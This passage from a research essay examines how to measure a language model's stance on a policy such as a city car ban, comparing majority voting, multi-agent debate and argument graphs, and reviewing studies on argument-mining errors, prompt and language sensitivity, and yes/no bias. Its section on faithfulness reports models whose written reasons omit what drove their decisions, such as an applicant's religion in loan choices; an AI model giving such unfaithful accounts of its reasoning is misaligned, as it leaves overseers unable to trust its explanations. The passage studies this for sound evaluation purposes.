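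Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each participant has a weight for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for every answer of that kind it has just read. Suppose a participant's weights sum to S, its probability of giving the correct answer is p, and it reads n answers. If the others are on average just as likely to be correct, it should expect np correct answers, and its expected new probability is

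(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value, whatever its history. In the car-ban case, a participant might start with weights of 4 for yes and 6 for no, which is 40% yes. It then reads five answers and should expect two of them to be yes, which would bring the weights to 6 and 9, still 40% yes. One debate might produce four yes answers and raise the figure to 53%, but other debates lower it by as much. Discussion may even make the final vote less accurate, because participants who have read one another's answers no longer make their mistakes independently.

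The data fit this account fairly well, since the average accuracy of the five copies hardly changed from round to round. But the account leaves out the reasons that argumentation depends on, because its participants only count answers. Someone who reads "yes, because the proposal exempts disabled residents" adds 1 to yes, as if the message had only said yes. The theorem therefore shows that debate is pointless if reasons have no effect of their own, but leaves open whether they do. The companion result about voting, that a large enough vote will almost certainly be right, assumes that the correct answer is already the language model's most likely one. Bahuguna found that this assumption often fails on hard questions.

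Choi and colleagues also showed how much a debate could gain if participants recognised the correct answer. When they stopped any copy that had reached the correct answer from changing it, accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, but this method requires an answer key. Two versions that needed no key pulled the copies towards the majority answer and raised accuracy to about 76%, just below the plain vote.

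### Replies to the martingale result

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues describe participants who use one another's answers to infer a hidden concept behind the question. The two theorems don't conflict, because they assume that participants learn in different ways. Which theorem applies to actual models depends on how those models learn, and most replies to Choi and colleagues try to build models that learn in the way more favourable to debate.

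Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made two changes to debate. They drew extra samples and started with the most varied selection, to make a correct answer more likely to be present. They also trained the model to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answers and to take account of others' confidence. If correct answers tend to come with more confidence, belief should drift towards them. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar drift by training models to criticise what they read in a way that favours the truth.

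Neither kind of training would work for stances on policy, because both reward correct answers and a stance has no answer key. Choosing varied samples doesn't require one, but it would distort the measurement. If a debate about the car ban had begun with five samples for yes and five for no, those samples would not have shown that the model prefers no.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide debate's advantage over a vote into three parts:

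gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Debate's gain in accuracy over voting is HR + NI − VL. H is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one participant had the right answer, and R is the fraction of these that debate gets right. N is the share on which no participant had the right answer, and I is the fraction of these that debate gets right. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that debate gets wrong. Suppose H is 10%, N is 15% and V is 75%. If R is 40%, I is 5% and L is 3%, the gain is 4 + 0.75 − 2.25 = 2.5 percentage points. If L is 7% instead, debate is 0.5 points less accurate than the vote.

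The same accounting applies to argumentation. The argument about the exemption recovers a correct minority answer if the ban is a good idea, but it may have overturned a correct vote if the exemption doesn't exist. Nobody can estimate R or L for policy stances without an answer key.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.79% accuracy on eight sets of questions, against 71.58% for a vote of 20 samples that used a similar amount of computation. About 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points. The morality result is only weak evidence that debate would help with policy questions, because the test questions had official answers and the gain amounts to about a dozen questions.

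Zhao and colleagues found no such gain with an older and slightly smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which behaved much as the martingale model predicts. Better models may be better at recognising good reasons. If so, the case for voting over debate could weaken as models improve, though results from two small models are weak evidence of a trend.

### Explanation and correction are separate benefits

Researchers who build argumentative systems usually claim benefits besides accuracy. Freedman and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, whereas an ArgLLM calculates its verdict from its arguments and scores. This property and the guarantees about users' corrections apply to a car ban as well as to a medical claim. A vote count is as easy to check as an ArgLLM's calculation, but it comes with no reasons to inspect.

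A sound calculation can start from bad scores, so none of this makes the verdict more accurate. Explanation and accuracy are also somewhat in tension. When the claim starts at 0.5, the arguments explain the whole verdict, but these versions were the least accurate except in forecasting. The more accurate versions start from a model's direct judgement, which the graph doesn't explain. When MArgE calls a claim true, part of the reason is often that GPT-4o mini had already judged it true.

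The practical value of corrections is also uncertain, because Freedman and colleagues showed only single cases and did not test whether corrections improve accuracy overall. Users who know the subject might be more accurate than both the model and the vote, but users with strong opinions about cars might be less accurate than either.

### How far the accuracy results reach

None of the studies reported here applies an argumentation semantics to repeated samples from one model on a policy question. The debate study collected five samples per question but only counted them, and built its graphs from other material. Ng and colleagues merged arguments from different systems, as did Gorur and colleagues, but both groups asked about facts and future events rather than policy.

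For a factual premise, such as whether the ban would cut pollution, the results favour a vote over an untrained ArgLLM with a neutral start. They don't show that a graph built from the samples themselves would be less accurate than a vote. The arguments in that kind of graph, including objections such as the exemption, are ones the model produced without being prompted for an attack.

Researchers could test this on cities that have already restricted cars. They would ask a model many times what happened to pollution or to disabled residents' access, without letting it look up the results. They would then take a majority vote and build an argument graph from the same samples, and compare both with the recorded outcomes. The most useful figure would be how often a correction found in one sample out of ten is true. The test would not show whether the restrictions were worth having.

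## Whether the argument graph represents the model's reasons

If a researcher turns the ten car-ban samples into an argument graph and gets "yes", although six of the samples said "no", a critic could object that the result reflects the graph builder's judgment and not the model's. None of the ten samples weighed the exemption against the worry about access. Someone else, or another model, decided that c answers b, and a formula then computed the "yes" from the graph.

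Researchers can test this objection by counting the mistakes that graph builders make. These counts apply to policy questions better than most accuracy results do, because whether one statement attacks another doesn't depend on whether the ban is a good idea. People can mark the attacks in a political debate and use the markings as an answer key.

### Arguments written on request

Many systems ask the model for new arguments instead of collecting the reasons in its answers. The prompt in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* tells the model to argue a side only if it has a convincing argument, but explains "convincing" as a non-zero probability that the claim is true or false. Almost any claim about a car ban would pass that test. An attacking argument in such a graph therefore shows that the model can write one, but not that the argument influenced its answers. Ng and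 colleagues make a stronger claim, that each tree of generated arguments "structurally reflects the reasoning process" of its model.

The reasons a model offers after a decision may differ from those it used while deciding. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that, like policy questions, have no clearly right answer. They compared the reasoning before each verdict with the justification the model then presented. A judge model sorted both by type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. In the eight models with readable reasoning, the two types matched in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Some of the mismatches may be sorting errors, since one model did all the sorting.

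Building the graph from spontaneous samples avoids asking the model for its reasons, but the samples may still contain only a justification of the answer rather than the reasons behind it. GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries of theirs.

### Merging paraphrases

The builder next has to decide which reasons are the same. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 argumentation tasks, including rating how similar two arguments are on a four-step scale. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.441 on the similarity task, and a smaller model trained on that task reached 0.636. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) To merge reasons, the builder only has to decide whether they are the same or different, which should be easier than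 choosing among four grades.

Merging too much can be as harmful as merging too little. Suppose one of the six samples about access had added that the exemption doesn't cover disabled residents' carers. If the builder merged that sample with the other five, c would defeat the objection about carers without answering it.

### Missed attacks

Finding the relations between arguments seems to be the weakest step. In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) had models extract whole graphs from several kinds of discussion, including the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. On those debates, 44% of the relations reported by the most precise set-up were correct, and it found 22% of the relations human annotators had marked. Among pairs in which it had correctly identified both statements, it missed 763 relations but confused support with attack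 only 18 times.

Those figures probably overstate the problem for the car ban. The models were small, they were instructed to leave out any relation they were unsure of, and people in live debates often leave the link between two remarks unstated. Results are better on short, tidy texts. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used GPT models to build graphs of 42 textbook arguments and got 80.57% of the relations right, counting only arguments in which at least two statements matched the textbook's. A specially trained classifier in *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) scored 79.0 out of 100 on other short texts. But when Pirozelli and colleagues tested student essays, the F1 score for finding links was 0.23 with the correct statements supplied and 0.004 without them. Much of that drop came from counting a statement only if it matched the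 annotators' wording exactly.

The grounded extension uses only attacks, which are harder to find than supports. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 models label pairs of statements from student essays. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.63 for supports and 0.43 for attacks, although the score for attacks is based on only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs. Having models debate every pair barely helped, since it corrected 249 labels but introduced 236 errors. Debating only the 332 least certain pairs corrected 84 labels and introduced 48 errors.

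On the car ban, a single missed attack changes the verdict from yes to undecided if the builder keeps the six copies of b apart. Call them b₁ to b₆, and suppose the builder misses only c's attack on b₆. The grounded extension then contains nothing but c:

F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {c}

Argument c no longer protects a from b₆, and c answers an objection to the ban but is not a reason to adopt it. If the builder also misses a's attack on b₆, nothing attacks b₆, so b₆ is accepted and defeats a, and the verdict becomes no.

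If the builder misses each attack 10% of the time, independently, it will miss at least one of c's six attacks 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Merging the copies leaves c with only one attack, which the builder will miss 10% of the time. Real errors on near-identical sentences would tend to occur together, so the chance of missing at least one attack when the copies are separate is probably below 47%.

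A second model that reviews the graph may not catch such a mistake. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural defects, such as missing fields and loops, in graphs of 112 short texts. Their reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found nearly all of them, but the defects did not include missed attacks. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2% of the correct graphs. It flagged graphs more often when they contained an exception, a premise that blocks an argument, and it sometimes mistook the exception for support. Argument c plays much the same role in the car-ban graph, so the same mistake there would turn the answer to the access objection into a reason for the objection.

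### Scores and the choice of semantics

Methods that grade arguments also need scores, usually from a model. When Ajjour and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate arguments as low, medium or high in quality, its F1 score was 0.504. Judging quality was the weakest of the five skills they tested, and it improved less with model size than most of the others did.

Model judges also score arguments too highly. *ARGORA* (2026) reports that they tend to give scores of exactly 0 or 1, and often give 0.8 or more to both good and bad arguments. Without c, the car-ban scores of 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b produced a claim strength of 0.40. If a judge gave both arguments 0.9, they would cancel out and leave the claim at 0.5. ARGORA rules out 0 and 1 and averages separate scores for relevance, evidence and logic. This stops a single score from defeating an argument outright, but the average is still too high if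 all three scores are too high.

The choice of semantics has no error rate in the same sense, because no formula is the correct one. It can still change the result. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, the same generated arguments gave accuracy 3 points higher with DF-QuAD than with the grounded extension. A language model made the final decision only in the grounded version, so the semantics may not explain the whole gap. On the car ban, the missed attack on b₆ has a different effect under each rule:

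| Rule | All attacks found | c's attack on b₆ missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | undecided |
| Preferred | yes | one extension for the ban, one against |
| DF-QuAD, six copies of b | 0.60 (yes) | 0.37 (no) |

### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who build these systems often call their graphs faithful explanations. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) makes this claim about a system that calculates each prediction from a graph, so the graph is faithful by design in that sense.

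In another sense, an explanation of the model's answers is faithful only if it identifies what produced them. Calculating a verdict from a graph can't guarantee that, because "yes" would still follow from the graph if whoever built it had invented all three car-ban arguments without reading the samples.

A formally valid reconstruction of an argument may not match the original text. *ReviewScore* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to rewrite criticisms from peer reviews as premises and conclusions. A logic program confirmed that every conclusion followed from its premises, and human annotators rated the rewritten arguments 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the original. That score is good, but it only measures faithfulness to what reviewers wrote. A graph built from a model's samples could match their text exactly and still omit whatever made the model answer as it did.

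### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use it to produce the answer. The last condition is easy to overlook, because a model can produce an answer directly from the prompt and then write reasoning that fits it.

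Researchers test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning by removing or changing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* lists several established methods, such as asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake, or replacing the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same in all these cases, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

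Other experiments change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They compared pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions but that it cited in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one application and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

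A graph of those two responses would contain an argument about debt and nothing about religion. The car-ban samples could also omit an influence if, for example, the prompt named the mayor's party and this affected the answers. This test doesn't require knowing the right decision, so researchers could apply it to policy questions by varying the party and counting the answers. They may not find an omission, since the models did cite what had influenced them in many other combinations of model and attribute.

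Even when the written reasons include the real one, a reader may not be able to pick it out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning off after each step and let the model continue 50 times. A step mattered if it changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model looked for its own mistake in two steps that read almost alike. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning and guessed which steps mattered fell far short of the best performance the data allowed.

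Du and colleagues also found that when small Qwen models solved mathematics problems, much of the reasoning came after the outcome was fairly settled. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to answer correctly at every step. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so these figures may not hold for policy questions. The method would still work for them, because checking whether a continuation reaches the original answer requires no answer key. A researcher with an open model could apply it to the sample that mentions the exemption to check whether "yes" became more likely when the exemption was mentioned.

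### A view worth defending

Defenders of argumentation can reply that the graph is useful even if its arguments didn't cause the model's answer. The reasons in a court's judgment can be good even if the judge had decided before writing them down. Likewise, a council can use the graph to assess whether there is a good case for the ban without knowing what happened inside the model.

Henselmans and colleagues take a similar position. They test whether a model can defend a contested moral verdict, since there is no answer key to check it against. A judge model chose critical questions to fit the type of argument, the tested model answered them, and two judges scored the answers. The defence failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored cases, and two of the nine models accounted for two thirds of the failures. Most weak defences involved hedging, and the model contradicted itself or abandoned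 its argument in only 2.1% of cases.

This is a good reply for someone deciding about the ban, but it doesn't justify saying that the model favours the ban. Henselmans and colleagues point out that a model may be able to defend a verdict without holding it stably. It might have defended "no" just as well if that had been its first answer. Their scoring also counts a qualified answer as weaker, even though a model should drop the access objection when told of the exemption. The safer conclusion from the graph is that the reasons in the ten samples, taken together, favour the ban.

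### Checks that would test a graph

Building the graph several times from the same ten samples would address the critic's objection most directly. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variability between runs and suggest choosing the most coherent graph. That makes sense for someone who wants one good graph, but it would hide variation that a measurement should report. A researcher could instead build twenty graphs from the same samples, some with a different builder model, and report how often each verdict occurs. They could then keep the builder fixed and draw new sets of samples. If the verdict changes more with the builder than with the samples, the critic is largely right.

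Removing one argument at a time shows what the verdict depends on. In the car-ban graph with merged copies, removing b leaves the verdict at "yes", while removing either a or c makes it "undecided". Since c comes from a single sample, the researcher should read the proposal before reporting anything.

Removing c from the graph tests the graph, but the researcher has to change the prompt to test whether the exemption influenced the model. *Position* (2026) describes a test that alters whatever was decisive according to the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Here the researcher would delete the exemption from the proposal and draw new samples. If the model answered yes just as often, the exemption probably had little influence on its answers, even if the one sample gave it as the reason.

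Running several semantics on the same graph takes almost no extra computation. If their results differ, as they do after the missed attack on b₆, the researcher should report the difference and look for the attack or score that causes it.

A person should also compare the graph with the samples. Two annotators did this for Pirozelli and colleagues' textbook graphs. Their scores averaged 2.96 out of 3 for completeness, where they gave identical scores 97% of the time, and 2.92 for adding nothing that the text didn't support, where they did so 88% of the time. Model judges agree less well. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), reconstructions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking beat a reference method's in 24% of comparisons when Claude was the judge, 35% with GPT-5.1 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three judges preferred the reference method overall.

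Bąba and Chudziak propose starting with the reliable check that takes the least effort: first a program for structural errors, then a solver that computes which arguments survive, then a model, and finally a person for whatever remains. With only a few arguments, a person can check everything. The merged car-ban graph has three arguments and therefore six possible attacks, while keeping the six copies of b separate raises that to 56. Whoever audits the graph should not see the verdict, because someone who knows that c decides the outcome may judge c's attack on b by whether they like the ban.

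## Whether a stance carries over to other wordings, languages and decisions

The ten car-ban samples all answer the same prompt. More samples would show how often that prompt produces a no, but not whether the answer changes with the wording, the language, or a request for a decision instead of an opinion. This matters because people who ask about the ban will phrase the question in their own way, often in another language, and a council may want a decision.

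Studying this requires no answer key, so most of the evidence here comes from political questions.

### Rewording the question

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, and varied the opening words of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and the small model Mistral 7B on 14. The temperature was 0, so random sampling can't explain these contradictions. On about a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed when choosing from a list of options and mostly disagreed when writing freely. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

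Newer models also change their answers. Alali and colleagues, whose nine models kept their stances on 24 issues in 118 of 216 cases, first asked each question directly and then in four other ways:

| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short argument against the model's first answer | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Short arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| Reversed question | 27 of 216 | 13% |
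| Language of a country concerned (seven models, 18 issues) | 30 of 126 | 24% |

A model may reasonably change its stance after hearing an argument, but translating the question gives it no new reason to. Yet on seven disputes between countries with different languages, the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

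The figure of 118 also leaves out some variation, because Alali and colleagues defined each stance as the majority answer to three paraphrases. Even with the direct question, at least one paraphrase produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 cases.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions and found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini highly stable under rephrasing. Röttger and colleagues, however, found GPT-3.5 unstable, so stability seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

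### From a questionnaire to a ballot

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two ways of measuring models' politics in Switzerland. On Smartvote, a 75-question policy questionnaire that candidates for parliament also answer, 66 models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then told nine leading models to vote on 48 federal referenda, giving them the official summaries in four languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98% of cases in the main version of the experiment, which left eight models to analyse. In the referenda, five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it leaned towards in the referenda, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

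Some models' votes also changed with the language of the prompt. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94% and Mistral Large on only 50%. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh prompts.

Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals in German, and Mistral on 83%. Whether yes was the progressive or the conservative vote made little difference. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals in the first group and 94% in the second, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

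Barmettler set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed. That removes sampling variation but not these shifts, so a researcher could get the same answer ten times at temperature 0 and still miss all of them.

The gap between the questionnaire and the referenda is harder to interpret than the gap between languages, because the two sets of questions covered different proposals and used different answer scales. A model's answers can favour higher minimum wages in general and oppose a particular bill to raise them without being inconsistent.

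### Replying to politicians

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 4,600 social media posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. Each model gets seven prompts per post. Five are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agrees with the post or supports it. For the other two, the model writes a reply to the politician and a comment to publish alongside the post.

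Osman and colleagues compared these methods on 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched in 1,460 cases. The multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment expressed the same stance in only 714 of those 1,460 cases (48.9%), or 36% of the original 2,000.

The methods may disagree even when the model hasn't reversed its stance, since a cautious "partly agree" in a reply and "neutral" on a multiple-choice question may express much the same view. In 90 assessments of 30 cases of disagreement, two annotators found 22 weak or qualified stances, ten responses that missed the post's main point, nine that cited a lack of information, five refusals and three labelling errors by the judge model.

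### What a hundred answers are worth

Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of the car-ban question and draws ten answers to each. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other, so these hundred answers say less about the model's general tendency than single answers to a hundred wordings would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the effective number of independent answers in a group of n:

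n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two answers in the group. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, each wording contributes 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent answers, and all ten wordings contribute about 18. If 40 of the hundred answers are yes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.62, instead of 0.31 to 0.50 for a hundred independent answers.

Collecting more answers per wording hardly helps, because each wording can contribute at most 1/ρ = 2 independent answers. Even a million answers to these ten wordings would count as no more than 20 independent ones.

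Samples from any one wording are still independent of each other. The correlation arises when the researcher wants the average over wordings, because each wording has its own frequency. Suppose the model says yes 5% of the time to five of the wordings and 75% of the time to the other five. The average is 40%, and the variance of a single answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It splits into two parts:

0.24 (total) = 0.1175 (within wordings) + 0.1225 (between wordings)

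The share between wordings is ρ, here about 0.51. Someone who samples only one of these prompts can't detect that half of the variance.

Lowering the temperature can increase the share of variation that comes from differences between wordings. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that for their four largest models, the total variation stayed roughly the same at lower temperatures, but more of it came from differences between prompts. In the example, always taking the more likely answer would turn 5% into 0% and 75% into 100%. Each wording would then get the same answer every time, but five of the ten would get yes and five would get no.

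Correlations in real studies vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models gave a total of 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether solutions to problems were correct, ten times each. Correlations on a balanced set of problems ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. That task had known answers, and the judgments were grouped by problem rather than by paraphrase of one question. The 0.5 used for the car ban is therefore only an assumption, and a researcher would have to measure the real figure.

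### A design that separates the sources

To measure it, the researcher can vary everything that shouldn't affect the answer. For the car ban, that could mean:

- eight wordings;
- four languages;
- two orders of the answer options;
- two directions, "Should the city adopt the ban?" and "Should the city reject the ban?"

All the combinations make 128 prompts, and five samples of each make 640 answers. The researcher records which side each answer takes, so "no" to rejecting the ban counts as support for it. The average over all the answers estimates the model's general support, and an analysis of variance divides up the spread:

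total = wording + language + order + direction + interactions + sampling

The language part, for example, comes from comparing the averages for the four languages and subtracting the differences expected by chance. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when a wording matters only in Italian. The repeated samples are needed to tell interactions from random variation.

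Asking about other policies as well shows whether a model's answers depend on the policy. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) compares how much answers vary between policies with how much they vary between reworded versions of the same policy. If rewording a policy changes the answers as much as switching to another policy does, the answers are little evidence of the model's stance on either policy.

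Debevc and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt, which allowed 134,400 combinations, so they drew 300 that covered each feature evenly. That is too few to estimate every interaction between the features. Changing the language often moved a model's Political Compass score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

The effect of language on a model's stance can depend on the topic. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten texts for one side, ten against it and ten neutral ones, and a statistical classifier measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. The effect of language that was consistent across topics accounted for only 1% of the total variance, while the interaction between language and topic accounted for 6.4%. So a single correction for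 a language such as Greek would not work on every topic.

Most of the variation, 88%, was among the ten neutral texts for the same model, language and topic, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't change this. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the wording of the prompts. That probably overstates the effect of wording, because the prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of the topic, and the classifier added its own errors. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues with nearly the opposite result, in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance and phrasing under 2%. Part of the difference may be that scores for a whole questionnaire average out shifts on individual questions. That averaging doesn't help a researcher who wants a model's stance on one policy.

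### Models that say no, or yes, to everything

The reversed question matters because some models tend to answer no, or yes, whatever the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer mixes the model's verdict with its bias toward that word and toward that option's position in the prompt. It cites 2025 experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The models too often said yes to both or no to both. These answers were stable across repeated samples, so more sampling would not have revealed the problem.

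A pair of opposite questions can. Let y₁ be the share of yes answers to "Should the city adopt the ban?" and y₂ the share to "Should the city reject the ban?" If the habit adds the same amount b to both shares, then

b = (y₁ + y₂ − 1) / 2

support for the ban = (1 + y₁ − y₂) / 2

Suppose the model answers yes 40% of the time when asked whether to adopt the ban and 30% of the time when asked whether to reject it. Then b is −0.15 and support is 55%. The model usually answers no to both questions, but its answers lean slightly towards the ban.

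*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured b in this way for judgments about stories and found an average of −0.11. If the 40% of yes answers on the car ban contained a bias of that size, correcting for it would raise support to 51%. But b depended heavily on the combination of model and language, and its sign changed in 19 of 48 cases when the questions contained a negation. Researchers therefore have to measure b for the specific question they are studying.

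*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) asked five models about legal texts, and its published counts suggest that four of them lean towards "yes" in English. The paper instead concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. For the questions that began "Do you disagree", however, it compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had rejected the statement under a neutral wording, although "no" here means accepting the statement. A more direct check is to add up the shares of "yes" answers to "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", which should come to 100% if the word itself makes no difference. They come to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models.

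Reversing a question tests consistency only if giving the same answer to both versions would be a contradiction. Alali and colleagues asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and, as the reverse, whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, but someone could consistently say yes to both.

Barmettler attributes the no votes of Grok and Mistral to an aversion to change. But a yes on these ballots always meant accepting the proposal, so a habit of answering no would produce the same votes. Asking whether voters should reject the proposal would separate the two explanations, because a model averse to change would answer yes, while a model that habitually answers no would still do so. Mistral's many yes votes in Romansh suggest that it has no general aversion to change.

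Changing the order of the options addresses a model's tendency to choose by position. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end. Averaging over both orders brings its score back to the centre, but a model that always agreed could still end up off-centre. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral judgments were sensitive even to a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

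The original and reversed wordings of a statement should also have equal weight. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) collected 2,160 answers per policy statement, using six versions of the statement, 12 instructions and 30 samples for each combination. Four versions keep the original direction and two reverse it. If the answers were simply averaged on a scale from −1 to 1, a model that always agreed would score (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33 in favour.

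### What each aggregator does with a biased model

Majority voting does not correct the bias toward "no". If 40% of the answers are yes when the model is asked whether the city should adopt the ban, and 30% are yes when it is asked whether the city should reject it, the majority answer is "no" to both. More samples make both verdicts more certain, because "no" is the most likely answer to each prompt.

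Frequencies have the same problem, but the researcher can notice it more easily and see how large it is, because the two shares sum to 0.70 instead of 1. Both methods improve if the researcher pools the two directions and counts support for the ban, which gives 55%, a narrow majority in favour.

Pooling can't help if bias determines every answer. A model that always says no would get 50% support, which would look like a balanced view even though its answers contain no information about its view of the ban. Debevc and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B. It scored near the centre of the Political Compass, but its answers to individual propositions leaned left or right no more consistently than chance.

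Argumentation is less affected by the word "no", because the graph builder sorts reasons by their content. It can also detect some mismatches between answers and reasons. For example, a sample might answer "no" when asked whether to reject the ban, then give the reason that disabled residents would lose access. A vote would count that sample as support for the ban, while an argument graph would record an objection to it.

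But argumentation can't recover reasons that the bias kept out of the samples. If a model answers "no" and then justifies it, a bias towards no will produce more objections and fewer replies to them. In the car-ban samples, one in four yes answers mentioned the exemption, so it appeared in 10% of all samples. If a stronger bias cut the yes answers from 40% to 10%, the exemption would appear in only 2.5%. The chance that ten samples all omit it would rise from 35% to 78%, and the graph would not show the omission. Collecting arguments from both directions of the question makes the exemption more likely to appear.

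ArgLLM avoids this problem by requesting arguments for and against the claim, but these may be uneven. In *Clash of Languages*, a judge model compared pairs of texts that the same model had written for and against a position. It found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and in those it favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. Suppose the same happens with the car ban, so that the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the attacking one 0.6, whether the claim is that the ban should be adopted or rejected. From a neutral start, DF-QuAD then gives both claims a strength of 0.60. The two strengths should sum to 1, so testing both claims exposes the bias. Amayuelas and colleagues did not reverse their topics, so their result may instead show that models lean towards particular positions, such as support for environmental policies.

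The model that builds the argument graph may also tend to answer "no". If so, it will miss attacks when asked whether one argument attacks another, and a single missed attack can change the verdict. The researcher can check for this by also asking whether the target survives the argument, so that "no" indicates an attack.

### When there is no single stance to recover

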